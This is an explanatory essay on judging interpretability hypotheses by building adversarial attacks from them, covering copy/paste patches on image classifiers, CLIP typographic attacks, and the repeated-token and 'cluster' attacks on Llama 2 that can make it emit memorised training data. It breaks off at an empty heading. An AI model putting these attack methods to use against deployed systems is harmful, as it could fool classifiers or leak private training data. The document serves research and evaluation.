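# Testing an explanation of a neural network by building an attack from it

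## What the test is and how much a success can show

An interpretability hypothesis is a claim about how a neural network produces its outputs. Researchers form one by studying the network's inner workings or how its answers change when parts of the input change. One way to test the claim, called the test by attack, is to use it to design an input on which the network should fail if the claim is true, and then see whether the network fails. Researchers have applied this test to image classifiers and language models, and they disagree about what a success proves. The disagreement is partly about networks and partly about evidence in general.

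### Networks, hypotheses and attacks

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. In an image classifier, the input numbers are the brightness values of pixels, and the output is a score for each label the network can give, such as "goldfish" or "school bus". In a language model, the input is text cut into words or pieces of words called tokens, and the output is a score for each token that might come next. The calculation runs through layers, each of which multiplies numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sums. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them over a very large number of examples until the outputs are mostly right, so the developers know the procedure but not the method of calculation it produces.

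The smallest component of a neural network is the neuron, which computes a single number, called its activation, for each input. Language models also contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses "circuit" for a subset of components and connections that jointly contribute to a particular behaviour. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every activation in it, but this does not reveal what each neuron does, because a concept that a human would recognise often spreads over many neurons, and one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

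Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the work of explaining a network into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and validate the description. Until the third step, the description is only a hypothesis. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, complain that much of the literature stops too early. In their example, a researcher generates a picture that strongly activates a neuron, decides that it resembles some object X, and declares the neuron an X-detector. The resemblance may be only the researcher's interpretation. A slightly better researcher checks whether the neuron activates more reliably on inputs that contain X than on inputs that do not. According to *Unboxing the Black Box*, a 2025 review, one of the field's key challenges is to separate explanations that reflect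 the network's computation from narratives that humans have imposed on it.

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a network give a wrong answer. Usually the designer makes small changes to an ordinary input until the network gets it wrong. According to *Explainable Information Retrieval* (2022), a survey of methods for explaining search systems, these changes can also serve as explanations, because they indicate which parts of the input must change, and by how much, to alter the result. Other attacks make obvious changes. In a copy/paste attack, the designer pastes one natural image into another, such as a traffic light into a photograph of a bee, and a person would still see the bee at once. An automatic search can find many adversarial examples without anyone having an explanation of why they work.

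### Three strengths of claim

"The attack confirmed the explanation" can mean at least three things, depending on how strong the explanation's claim was. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them, because many of the photographs come from fishermen showing off their catch. Suppose a researcher suspects that a particular classifier does this.

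The weakest claim is that an input feature (some part or property of the input) is associated with an output, for example that fingers in a picture raise the score for "fish". This claim is not about the inside of the network. A successful attack can support it quite directly, because pasting fingers into a picture is an intervention. If the answer changes, then the fingers, or something that came along with them, changed it.

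A stronger claim is that a particular component produces the association, for example that one neuron in a late layer activates on fingers and raises the fish score. This could be false even if the weaker claim is true, because another neuron, or forty of them together, might produce the association. The direct check is ablation, in which the researcher removes or neutralises the neuron and sees how the output changes. If pasted fingers still produce "fish" without the neuron, it was not necessary. Even if a component passes such checks, others may also contribute. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal in language models. Researchers have found a single direction in activation space that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request, but this does not show that the direction is the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

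The strongest claim is that the network runs a specific algorithm. For example, it might compute one score for fingers and another for scales, add them, and answer "fish" if the sum is higher than every other label's score. A competing algorithm might count fingers only where scales are also present. An attack can distinguish the two, because pasting fingers onto a photograph of a shoe should produce "fish" under the first algorithm but not the second. But many other algorithms would also give "fish" for that shoe. Barez and colleagues argue that showing that an intervention changes a behaviour is a much weaker claim than showing that one has precisely identified the mechanism. Claims this strong are also rare outside simple settings. According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), most successful mechanistic explanations come from narrow tasks with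 fixed inputs.

An explanation can identify the right component and still describe it wrongly. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a model that translates from English into Spanish, where "the doctor" must become either *el doctor* or *la doctora*. In its training data, every doctor is male and every male person is a doctor. A researcher finds a neuron whose activation makes the article masculine. The neuron could be detecting doctors or men, and only the first would show that the model is biased. Tests on the training data cannot settle which it is, because the two descriptions agree in every case there. A sentence about a doctor who is plainly a woman makes a good small attack because the two descriptions predict different results. The model should wrongly choose the masculine article if the neuron detects doctors,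 but not if it detects men.

### The steps, and the two orders in which researchers take them

The fish case also shows how the test works. The researcher first studies the network, perhaps by collecting the photographs that receive the highest fish scores and noticing how many contain hands. She then states the hypothesis, at one of the three strengths, in a form that could turn out false. She uses it to predict a failure that nobody would otherwise expect, namely that the network should classify a photograph of a shoe with fingers pasted along the edge as "fish". She needs to name the wrong answer in advance because an output of "handbag" would also be a failure, but not the one she predicted. Finally, she makes the picture and runs the network on it.

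The researcher should also run a control attack, which changes the input in a comparable way but not as the hypothesis recommends. Any patch pasted over a shoe hides part of the shoe and puts an odd edge in the picture, and either might be enough to upset the classifier. Here the control could be a bunch of carrots of the same size and colour as the fingers, pasted in the same position. If the classifier answers "fish" for the fingers but still answers "shoe" for the carrots, she has learned something from the hypothesis that she could not have learned by pasting at random. If it answers "fish" for both, she has learned very little from the hypothesis. Räuker and colleagues list comparison with random baselines among the ways to measure how much confidence an interpretation deserves. Finally, she should compare the two success rates over enough photographs that luck does not decide the result.

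Sharkey and colleagues list handcrafted adversarial examples as one of several ways to validate a description. Others include predicting the effect of ablating a component, replacing part of the network with a handmade substitute, and trying the method on a toy network whose workings people already know. They add that testing a hypothesis often takes several approaches. Räuker and colleagues warn that an interpretation is valid only for the kind of data on which someone has tested it. An attack has an advantage here over checks on ordinary data, because it tests the hypothesis on inputs that such data would never include.

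In the fish case, the explanation came first and the attack second. Security researchers also worry about attacks developed in this order. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (2021) describes how an adversary who learns which features most influence a model can use that knowledge to design more effective attacks.

Researchers can also start from a known weakness, form a hypothesis about its cause, and derive a new attack to confirm it. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, starting from a weakness that was already public. When a user asks a language model to repeat one word many times, the model often breaks off and produces unrelated text, sometimes text that it appears to have memorised from its training data. Yona and colleagues traced this to the attention sink,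 a pattern in which the first token of a text draws far more attention than its content warrants. In the models they studied, the first attention layer marks the opening token, and then one or two neurons in an early layer respond to the mark by adding very large values to that token's internal representation. Later layers therefore attend heavily to that token.

The explanation of the weakness depends on how the network marks the opening token. In Llama 2, an open model from 2023, the first layer's heads attend to tokens that differ from the current one. The opening token has nothing before it, so it can attend only to itself, which marks it. In a long run of the same word, the only different tokens are in a short prefix, whose influence fades as the run grows. The network therefore treats the repeated words as if each were the start of a text. When Yona and colleagues set the suspected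 neurons to zero, the abnormally large values shrank for both the opening token and the repeated ones.

So far the hypothesis only explains the failure that prompted it, which it was almost bound to do. But it also leads to a new prediction. Different heads in the first layer of Llama 2 handle different groups of tokens, so two different tokens from the same group should also confuse the head, even without repetition. Yona and colleagues call this the cluster attack. When they gave the model the fragments "Sch" and "Com", both from one head's group, the sizes of the internal representations were about 18.4 and 16.5, far above the values for ordinary tokens. A defence that only filters out repeated words would miss such an input.

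This is good evidence about the inside of the network, since ordinary tokens serve as a rough control and the neurons had already been tested by ablation. It is weaker evidence about the failure itself. Yona and colleagues say they did not measure how often the cluster attack succeeds, because leaks of training data are hard to verify. They also found tokens that do not produce a sink in Llama 2 no matter how often they are repeated, and the behaviour of the first attention layer was specific to Llama 2 among the models they studied.

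Neither order is safer in every respect. A researcher who starts from a known weakness already knows that the network is fragile in that region, so nearby inputs may well break it even if the explanation is wrong. One who starts from an explanation avoids this problem, but may try a dozen attacks and report only the one that worked. Lee and colleagues call prediction the strongest form of evaluation. In either order, the evidence should come from predictions that the researcher made before seeing the result.

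### How far a success should raise belief

How much credit is a question with a numerical answer, at least in principle. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false:

likelihood ratio = P(success | hypothesis true) / P(success | hypothesis false)

To update on a successful attack, multiply the prior odds on the hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of success if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability of success if it is false. If this ratio is 1, even an impressive success is no evidence for the hypothesis.

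In the fingers example, with invented numbers, the researcher gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.3 before the test. If it is true, she thinks the attack is 90% likely to succeed (not certain, since her pasting may be clumsy). Suppose first that the classifier is so fragile that attacks of this kind succeed 60% of the time even when the hypothesis is false. Of 100 such hypotheses, 30 would be true, and 27 of these would lead to a successful attack. The other 70 would be false, and 42 of these would also lead to a successful attack. True hypotheses would account for 27 of the 69 successes, so a successful attack raises her probability from 0.3 to about 0.39.

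Suppose instead that such attacks succeed only 5% of the time when the hypothesis is false. The 30 true hypotheses still produce 27 successes, but the 70 false ones produce only 3.5. A success now raises belief in the hypothesis to about 0.89, even though the hypothesis, the picture and the network's answer could be the same in both cases.

| | Attacks succeed 60% of the time anyway | Attacks succeed 5% of the time anyway |
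|---|---|---|
| Belief before the test | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Chance of success if the hypothesis is true | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.5 | 18 |
| Belief after a success | 0.39 | 0.89 |

How much a successful attack supports the explanation depends on the base rate of success, which is how often attacks of the same kind succeed when no explanation guides them. Researchers can estimate this rate by running a control attack. The rate depends on what counts as success. It may be high if any wrong answer counts, but it will usually be much lower if the network must give the particular wrong answer the researcher predicted, out of perhaps a thousand labels. This is the practical reason for naming the wrong answer in advance.

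Repeating the test helps, but slowly. With a base rate of 60%, it takes about seven successes in a row to justify the same belief in the hypothesis as a single success at a base rate of 5%. This assumes that the successes are independent given whether the hypothesis is true, which is probably wrong if the same hand was pasted on all seven shoes.

The same arithmetic gives different answers for claims of different strength. Suppose the finger habit, if it exists, runs through either neuron A or neuron B, and the researcher thinks the two equally likely. Her belief that neuron A carries it therefore starts at 0.15. She pastes the fingers and the attack succeeds. With a base rate of 5%, her belief that the habit exists rises to 0.89, as before. But the attack would have worked equally well through either neuron, so the likelihood ratio between A and B is 1, and the 0.89 splits evenly, leaving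 neuron A at about 0.44. All of that increase comes from her stronger belief that the habit exists, so further successes of this sort could never raise her belief in neuron A above one half. For that she would need a test on which A and B give different results, such as ablating one of them and attacking again.

Nobody has exact values for these probabilities in a real case. The prior is a judgement, and "the hypothesis is false" covers everything from a hypothesis that is completely confused to a rival explanation that would lead an attacker to build the same picture. The calculation shows where two people who have seen the same attack can reasonably disagree.

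### Three views

Some researchers consider a successful attack strong evidence for the explanation, because someone with a wrong idea of the network would seldom find an input that makes it fail in just the way she predicted. Others think only experiments inside the network can confirm a mechanism, because an attack changes only the input and many mechanisms could produce the same failure. Some of them have drawn up formal criteria that a circuit must meet. A third view is that usefulness matters more than truth, so an explanation succeeds if it helps people find and repair flaws, whether or not it describes the mechanism correctly.

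The literature does not sort neatly into these views. Räuker and colleagues call designing adversaries a rigorous way to demonstrate that an interpretability tool is useful. This supports the third view at least as much as the first, since a tool can be useful while some of the explanations it suggests are false. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "mechanistic" for work that intervenes on a network's internals to establish causes, which is close to the second view. They also describe a pragmatic programme that pursues safety measures without complete understanding and an ambitious one that seeks complete understanding even if that takes a lot of resources, but they do not choose between the two.

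The views differ mostly on questions that experiments can address. Would the attack have worked without the explanation? If not, does its success single out one mechanism or only a family of them, and does the network's failure pass through the component that the explanation names? How well does the test perform on a network where researchers planted the flaw and so know the right answer? Should a failed attack count against an explanation as heavily as a success counts for it?

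The second view relies on experiments inside the network, which may not be reliable enough to support it. To test a circuit, researchers commonly replace the signals from everything outside it and measure faithfulness, meaning how closely the circuit on its own reproduces the behaviour of the whole network. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, show that this replacement changes the conditions under which the circuit operates. As a result, a circuit can score higher than another of equal size that actually reproduces the network's behaviour better. When they restored selected signals from the intact network in 100 of the persistent cases of this misranking, the ranking reversed in 96.

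## The view that a successful attack is strong evidence for the explanation

Researchers can easily produce explanations of a neural network that merely sound right. A large network has thousands of neurons, so a researcher who generates a picture for each will find some that seem to stand for familiar things. Räuker and colleagues report that explanations that seem very plausible often fail simple sanity checks or have counterexamples that are easy to find. But a researcher who predicts how a network will fail on a picture that nobody has made yet takes a risk, because anyone can make the picture, run the network and find that she was wrong.

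*Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021) draws the same contrast between developing an interpretation, which is easy, and showing that it leads to a useful understanding of the network, which is harder. Two of its four authors, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, also wrote the survey with Räuker, so the best-known experiment of this kind and the standard that supports it come partly from the same people.

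### Novel, valid and actionable insights

In their survey, Räuker and colleagues say that interpretability techniques should produce "novel, valid, and actionable insights". For the fish classifier, the insight about fingers is novel if ordinary testing had not already revealed it, valid if its predictions come true, and actionable if someone can use it, for example by adding photographs of empty hands to the training data. Räuker and colleagues also name two ways to check an interpretation by prediction: designing a new adversarial example from it, or adjusting the network by hand and seeing whether its behaviour changes as expected.

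Attacks can also use inputs that are not in the data researchers have collected. Räuker and colleagues give offensive language as an example of why this matters. People easily recognise offensive sentences, but no dataset contains every kind.

The standard applies to techniques, though, and a good technique can still produce a false explanation. To conclude that an explanation is probably true because it came from a good technique, we need to know how often the technique's explanations have led to attacks that failed. Räuker and colleagues object to cherry-picking partly for this reason. They want researchers to try their methods on tasks chosen at random or chosen to be difficult, and to say plainly if a method works only in some cases.

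In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) restate the "actionable" part of the 2022 standard. They would judge interpretability by how far its insights enable concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research, measured by concreteness and validation. This is mainly a demand for usefulness, which Casper also developed in a later argument about engineering. It gives limited support to the view that attacks reveal the truth about a network, since a false explanation can lead to a good repair by luck. The more important requirement for that view is the 2022 standard's requirement that insights be "valid".

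Lee and colleagues concentrate on validity. They argue that claims about how a network works must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, they call a claim falsifiable if a targeted test could in principle prove it wrong. They distinguish a prediction in machine learning, which is any output of a model, from a prediction in science, which is a statement of what should happen under specified conditions. Whether a scientific prediction succeeds or fails is evidence about whether the scientists have understood the system. They call this kind of prediction the strongest form of evaluation because it tests the researchers' account of why a model behaves as it does, whereas a benchmark score summarises what the model has already done.

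They extend their translation example to a case where nobody has thought of gender bias in machine translation. A researcher could examine how the model's internal representations of professions overlap with its representations of gender, and use the overlap to write sentences that she expects the model to mistranslate. She could do this even if the existing data contained no female doctors.

Lee and colleagues are less confident that anyone can do this reliably today. The researcher must commit to one measure of the overlap, because different measures predict different failures. Several internal faults can also cause the same pattern of failure, so a useful prediction has to distinguish between them. Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against their three criteria, and none meets all three. Maps of a model's attention fail every one. Probing trains a small classifier on a network's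 activations to find out what information they contain. Lee and colleagues rate it as reproducible but only "maybe" falsifiable and predictive.

### Prediction, accommodation and severe tests

The idea that predictions deserve special credit is much older than neural networks. In 1818 the French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson, who did not believe Augustin Fresnel's theory that light is a wave, worked out that it implied a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a small round disc. This seemed absurd, but François Arago did the experiment and found the spot. Fresnel had not built his theory to explain the spot, and the rival theory gave no reason to expect one. Philosophers call this novel prediction, in contrast to accommodation, in which a scientist constructs or adjusts a hypothesis to fit results she already has.

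It is easy to find an explanation that accommodates known results, even when the explanation is wrong. In an invented example, a classifier gets ten photographs wrong, and a researcher looks for something they have in common. She considers a hundred properties, such as red objects, strong shadows and text in the background, each of which appears in half of all photographs and has nothing to do with the errors. Any given property has about a 5.5% chance of appearing in at least eight of the ten. If the properties are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is more than 99%, so she will almost certainly find a "cause". But if she then predicts that the property she picked will also appear in at least eight of the next ten errors, she has only about a 5.5% chance of being right.

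Philosophers disagree about whether it matters in itself which came first, the hypothesis or the data. One argument that it doesn't is that both are the same in either order. According to the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo's account of severe testing, a result is good evidence for a claim only if it agrees with the claim and the test would very probably have given a less favourable result if the claim were false. Advance predictions have a good reputation because they often meet this condition, but timing is only a rough sign of whether a test is severe. An old result can severely test a hypothesis that nobody adjusted to fit it, while even an early prediction is a poor test if the predicted result was likely to happen anyway.

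Mayo's idea of a severe test fits the test by attack closely. In the earlier example with the pasted fingers, if attacks of the same kind succeed 5% of the time when the hypothesis is false, the test would expose a false hypothesis 95% of the time, which is fairly severe. If they succeed 60% of the time, it would do so only 40% of the time. Mayo criticizes assigning probabilities to hypotheses, so she would not calculate an updated belief as the earlier example did, but both approaches depend on the base rate of success.

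How severe a test is also depends on the claim being tested. Pasting in the fingers may be a severe test of whether fingers raise the fish score, but it hardly tests whether neuron A rather than neuron B is responsible. Anyone who holds that a successful attack is strong evidence therefore has to specify the claim it supports.

### The traffic light and the bee

People who defend this view most often have in mind an experiment by Casper and colleagues, who attacked ResNet50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into a thousand classes. Most attacks change pixels in ways that look like noise to a person, and the researchers wanted attacks that a person could describe. They took the idea from the ringlet butterfly, whose wings have spots that look like eyes and stun its predators.

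To get describable attacks, they used an image generator, which is a network that turns numbers into realistic pictures. Instead of adjusting the pixels of a patch directly, they adjusted the numbers inside the generator and let it draw the patch. In each round, a program pasted the patch into a photograph at a random position, having also applied random changes such as blurring and rotation. It then measured how far the classifier was from giving the target label, calculated how the generator's internal numbers should change to bring it closer, changed them slightly and started again. In symbols, the program looks for the change δ that minimises

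average over x, t and l of [ L(C(A(x, δ, t, l)), y) + R ]

Here x is the photograph, t the random transformation, l the position of the patch, and A the resulting picture. C is the classifier and y is the target label. L is small when the classifier is confident of the target label, and R is a penalty on grainy patterns. The program cannot choose x, t or l, so it has to find a patch that works across many photographs and positions. If all the photographs show bees, the patch has to work on bees in general, but it doesn't have to work on anything else.

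The patches covered one sixteenth of the picture. Casper and colleagues also tried two variants. One altered a region of a generated picture, and the other cut out the altered part, whatever its shape, and pasted it elsewhere.

The effects persisted when the patches were printed and photographed. The researchers printed the ten most effective of 100 patches and photographed each beside nine objects, including a banana and a toaster. The classifier's average confidence in the target label was 0.31, with a standard deviation of 0.32, so the patches worked very unevenly. When the researchers instead used ordinary pictures of the target class as patches in digital images, average confidence in that class was only 0.0024. Small crops from the centre of such pictures gave 0.0018. The optimised patches evidently contained something that ordinary pictures of the target did not.

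A person then had to decide what that something was. When the target was "fly" and the photographs showed bees, the patches contained coloured circles, so Casper and colleagues hypothesised that, to this network, "bee features plus colorful balls implies a fly". A patch made by adjusting pixels directly contained only fine patterns with no recognisable objects.

The researchers then asked whether the coloured circles were what fooled the classifier. The program rewards anything that raises the fly score, including textures that a person would overlook, so a patch might show circles but work because of something else. One of their own patches, made to target "pufferfish", illustrates the problem. Both the researchers and the network identified it as a crane, but on closer inspection it also had colours and patterning like a pufferfish's, which may have become more prominent when the program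 shrank the picture to patch size. A person who explained that attack by saying "the network confuses cranes with pufferfish" could easily have been wrong.

Copy/paste attacks address this doubt. Casper and colleagues looked for a natural object that resembled the coloured circles, chose a traffic light, and pasted a photograph of one into a picture of a bee. The classifier had labelled the original picture a bee with 55% confidence. With the traffic light added, it labelled the picture a fly with 97% confidence. Nobody had optimised the photograph to fool a network, so it could not contain a hidden pattern that the program had put there. The only thing carried over from the patch to the photograph was a person's readable description of the patch.

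This is a good argument, and it is the main reason to take the experiment seriously. The argument is stronger because the classifier gave the label the researchers had aimed for. Still, a bee is one of the easier things to turn into a fly. The two look alike, so a classifier that mislabels an altered image of a bee is far more likely to label it "fly" than "toaster". The classifier was also not very confident in the label "bee" before the attack.

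Casper and colleagues' result is harder to weigh because they selected their examples. For three of the four types of copy/paste attack they present, they tried up to ten natural patches. They pasted the chosen object into 50 photographs of the source class and showed the six for which confidence in the target label rose most. The average confidences they report before and after pasting also come from those six. The results therefore show that the attack can work very well but not how often it works. Casper and colleagues call their evaluation a proof of concept and say that future work should test such attacks more rigorously.

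The most important missing comparison is with objects that the hypothesis did not recommend. Neither the main text nor the appendices describe a trial that pasted random objects into the bee pictures and counted how many the network then classified as flies. The figures of 0.0024 and 0.0018 concern pictures of the target class, not arbitrary objects such as a teapot or a postbox, so they do not fill this gap. Without such a trial, nobody can say how severe the test was. A lucky success is also more likely in ten attempts than in one, and Casper and colleagues mention follow-up work that automates the search for copy/paste attacks and makes many more attempts.

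In the appendices, Casper and colleagues do compare their method with another way of getting ideas for attacks. For each class, they generated pictures that the classifier scored as highly typical of it, then looked for hints in them. They found little sign of traffic lights in the pictures for the fly class. In another of their attacks, pasting a blue object into a picture of an Indian elephant made the classifier label it an African elephant, but they found no sign of extra blue in the pictures generated for African elephants. They suggest that their method does better because it looks for features that work in a particular setting, such as a picture that already contains a bee. This is plausible, but they judged the hints by eye after they knew which objects had worked. Elsewhere in the appendices, they warn that recognising a feature is a very different task when one already knows what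 to look for.

The experiment can support the weakest of the three kinds of claim, that an input feature is associated with an output, and in this case only when the picture also contains a bee. Casper and colleagues mostly claim no more than this. They found that patches designed to turn traffic lights into flies looked different from patches designed to turn bees into flies, so it would be wrong to conclude that the network simply links traffic lights with flies.

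Even the association is less precise than "colourful balls" suggests. A traffic light also has a dark casing, a straight outline and a vertical row of lamps. Pasting in billiard balls and, separately, an empty black box would help show which of these features matter.

### Attacks suggested by the inside of the network

In the bee experiment, the hypothesis came from pictures that changed the output, and nobody needed to know what any neuron did. Several earlier attacks began with the network's activations, and these seem at first to provide evidence for stronger claims.

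Carter and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, mapped what an image classifier represents. They recorded the classifier's activations on a million random images from ImageNet's training data, arranged similar activations close together on a flat surface, and generated a picture for each part of the surface so that a person could browse the map. The part for "great white shark" contained the expected water and triangular fins, but also something that looked like a baseball. In a post on Google's research blog, Carter (2019) explains that this led to the hypothesis that the network was conflating the red stitching of a baseball with the open mouth of a shark. When the researchers pasted part of a picture of a baseball into a picture of a grey whale, the classifier's output changed to "great white shark".

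The attack was informative because the picture on the map was ambiguous. According to MacSurfer's *Shark or Baseball?*, a press account of the work, someone squinting at the picture might see either rows of white teeth and gums or the seams of a baseball. If it showed only teeth, and the network could distinguish teeth from stitching, adding a baseball should not have helped change the network's classification from whale to shark. The attack also went beyond the data used to make the map. Carter and colleagues note that an atlas shows only activations that occur in the sampled images, and whales with baseballs on them must be rare in any sample.

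The result is evidence that the network associates something about baseballs with the shark label. Saying that it "conflates" stitching with teeth is a stronger claim, because it implies that the two share a representation. The pasted baseball would have the same effect if the network represented them separately and both raised the shark score. Almost any round object might also have this effect, since grey whales and great white sharks are already similar in shape and setting. Pasting in a tennis ball would have been a useful control.

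On its blog, the company Exxact describes two more attacks from the same research. The features that distinguished scuba divers from snorkellers on the map looked partly like a locomotive, and the researchers guessed correctly that adding a patch from a picture of a train would make the network classify a snorkeller as a scuba diver. They also made it classify a frying pan as a wok by adding noodles. The train attack is better evidence for the explanation because few people would have thought of it without the map, whereas anyone who knows what people cook in woks might have thought of adding noodles.

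Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas made hypotheses about single neurons in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020). They built on a method called network dissection, which compares the places in a set of images where a neuron is active with the places where people have labelled a concept. As Räuker and colleagues explain, Mu and Andreas replaced single concepts with logical formulas. A formula might say, for instance, "water or river, but not blue". They scored each formula by its overlap with the neuron's activity:

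score = (places where the formula holds and the neuron is active) / (places where at least one of these is the case)

If the neuron is active in 200 places, the formula holds in 300, and the two overlap in 100, the score is 100/400, or 0.25. A perfect match would score 1.

The formula describes what activates the neuron, and the size of the neuron's outgoing weights indicates which labels it affects. Casper and colleagues report that Mu and Andreas used this information to find associations that the network should not have learned, then designed copy/paste attacks from them that caused misclassifications. Casper and colleagues give no success rate for these attacks. They point out that the method, unlike theirs, cannot search for an attack that turns one chosen class into another.

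The hypothesis here is of middle strength because it names a component, but the pasted content might affect the label mainly through other neurons. The description of the neuron might also be wrong in a way that the attack does not reveal. In the invented example with a score of 0.25, the formula and the neuron disagree in 300 of the 400 places, so the pasted object could easily activate the neuron for a reason the formula omits. The same limits apply to later work by Evan Hernandez and colleagues (2022), who described neurons in ordinary sentences instead of formulas and also used the descriptions to build attacks.

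The attacks on CLIP came closest to connecting a neuron with a failure. CLIP is an OpenAI network, trained on images and text, that scores how well each label in a list fits a picture. Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found neurons in CLIP that responded to the same concept in different forms. One neuron responded both to images of Spider-Man and to the written word "spider". According to OpenAI's announcement, images of text could often control how strongly such neurons activated, which gave the researchers a simple way to attack the model. If a written word activates the same neurons as the thing it names, writing the wrong word on an object should produce the wrong label.

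Goh and colleagues report that when a picture of a meerkat had the word "iPod" written across it eight times, the model gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. They call this a typographic attack. The attack did not require careful editing, and OpenAI's researchers say that photographs of handwritten text can often fool the model too. The Decoder describes an apple that was classified as an iPod when someone put a handwritten note saying "iPod" in the picture, and a dog that was classified as a pizza because of the word "pizza".

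These examples partly control for one another. If any piece of paper in front of an object could cause CLIP to fail, there would be no reason for the wrong answer to match the word on the paper. Errors that change to match the word are much harder to explain by luck than an attack that turns a bee into a fly. Among these early attacks, this is probably the best evidence that written words raise the score of matching labels, even without a published rate for the handwritten notes. However, rewording the candidate labels greatly reduces the errors, which suggests that the model also registers the apple and the piece of paper, and that the failure depends partly on how the labels are worded.

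The attacks are weaker evidence for the claim about neurons. Pictures on the internet often contain words that also appear in their captions, so a researcher who had never looked at a neuron could have guessed that CLIP would learn to rely on written words, and predicted the same failure. The attacks could also work if CLIP read text with one set of neurons, recognised objects with another, and combined the two only when it scored the labels.

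One example includes an observation from inside the network. The Decoder reports that when the researchers added dollar signs to a picture of a poodle, a neuron associated with finance became active and CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank. The neuron in the hypothesis therefore responded as expected during the attack. This is stronger evidence than the input and label alone, but the dollar signs may have activated the neuron and changed the label through separate mechanisms. To find out, someone would have to suppress the neuron and add the dollar signs again, much as later researchers ablated the components that CLIP uses to read text.

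## The view that only experiments inside the network can confirm a mechanism

Some researchers think only experiments inside the network, such as suppressing a neuron and repeating the attack, can confirm a mechanism. An attacker sees only what goes into a network and what comes out, so if two mechanisms always turn the same inputs into the same outputs, no attack can show which of them the network contains.

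### Two programs with the same fault

Suppose two programs each decide whether a year is a leap year. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. So 2000 was a leap year, but 1900 was not.

The first program counts a year as a leap year if it divides evenly by 4, because its programmer had never heard of the rule about centuries. The second programmer knew the rule and wrote a program that checks whether the year divides by 4, then whether it divides by 100, and puts century years through a final check. That check should be whether the year divides by 400, but the programmer typed 100 by mistake, so every century year passes. The two programs give the same result for every year, and both wrongly count 1700, 1800, 1900 and 2100 as leap years.

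A researcher who sees only the answers might suppose that the second program has no rule about centuries and predict it will get 2100 wrong. She would be right about 2100, 2200 and 2300, but her explanation would still be false. Her explanation and the true one predict the same answer for every year she could try, so the likelihood ratio between them is always 1.

An experiment inside the programs distinguishes them. If the researcher changes the result of the second program's final check from "pass" to "fail" while it works on 1900, its answer changes to "not a leap year". The first program has no final check. The difference also matters for repairs, because the first program needs a new rule and the second needs only one number corrected.

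The example is extreme because the two programs agree about every year. Rival explanations of a real network often disagree about some input, and an attack using that input can tell them apart. But the researcher has to think of the rival before she can look for such an input. And some rivals differ only in where the network does the computation, as with neuron A and neuron B in the fish classifier, and that difference need not affect any output.

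### Swapping activations between runs

Ablation shows what happens without a component, whereas activation patching gives the component the activation it would have had on a different input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence and stores the activation of the component she is testing. She then runs the model on the Colosseum sentence, but replaces the component's activation with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

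Researchers also call this an interchange intervention, and they can use it to test a whole algorithm. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two, holds their sum in a specified set of neurons, and then adds the third. The researcher runs the network on 4, 5 and 6 and records those neurons' activations, which should represent 9. She then runs it on 1, 2 and 3 with the recorded activations swapped in. In the algorithm, changing the first sum from 3 to 9 changes the answer from 6 to 12. If the network also outputs 12, the hypothesis has passed one test that it would probably fail if the network added the last two numbers first.

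Repeating this with many pairs of inputs gives the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts) / (all swaps tried)

The theory behind such tests is causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) says the theory provides a foundation for finding algorithms that people can understand and that faithfully simplify a network's detailed workings. An accuracy of 100% makes the algorithm a faithful explanation only for the swaps the researcher tried, and *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) says 100% is uncommon in practice. The researcher also has to choose which algorithms to test, and Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that someone who tests the wrong ones may miss the network's actual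 structure.

*Causal Scrubbing*, a paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a method that treats a hypothesis as a claim about which activations a researcher can swap without affecting the network's behaviour. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that certain neurons hold the sum of the first two. During a run on 1, 2 and 3, those neurons could take their activations from a run on 0, 3 and 8, because 0 and 3 also make 3, and the answer should still be 6. Neurons that play no part in the hypothesis could take their activations from any run. The researcher makes many such swaps and checks whether the network's behaviour stays the same.

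Redwood Research used the method to study how a small language model continues patterns it has seen earlier in a text, and how another small model checks whether brackets balance. Passing the test is stronger evidence for a hypothesis that allows many swaps, because one that allows hardly any will pass easily.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

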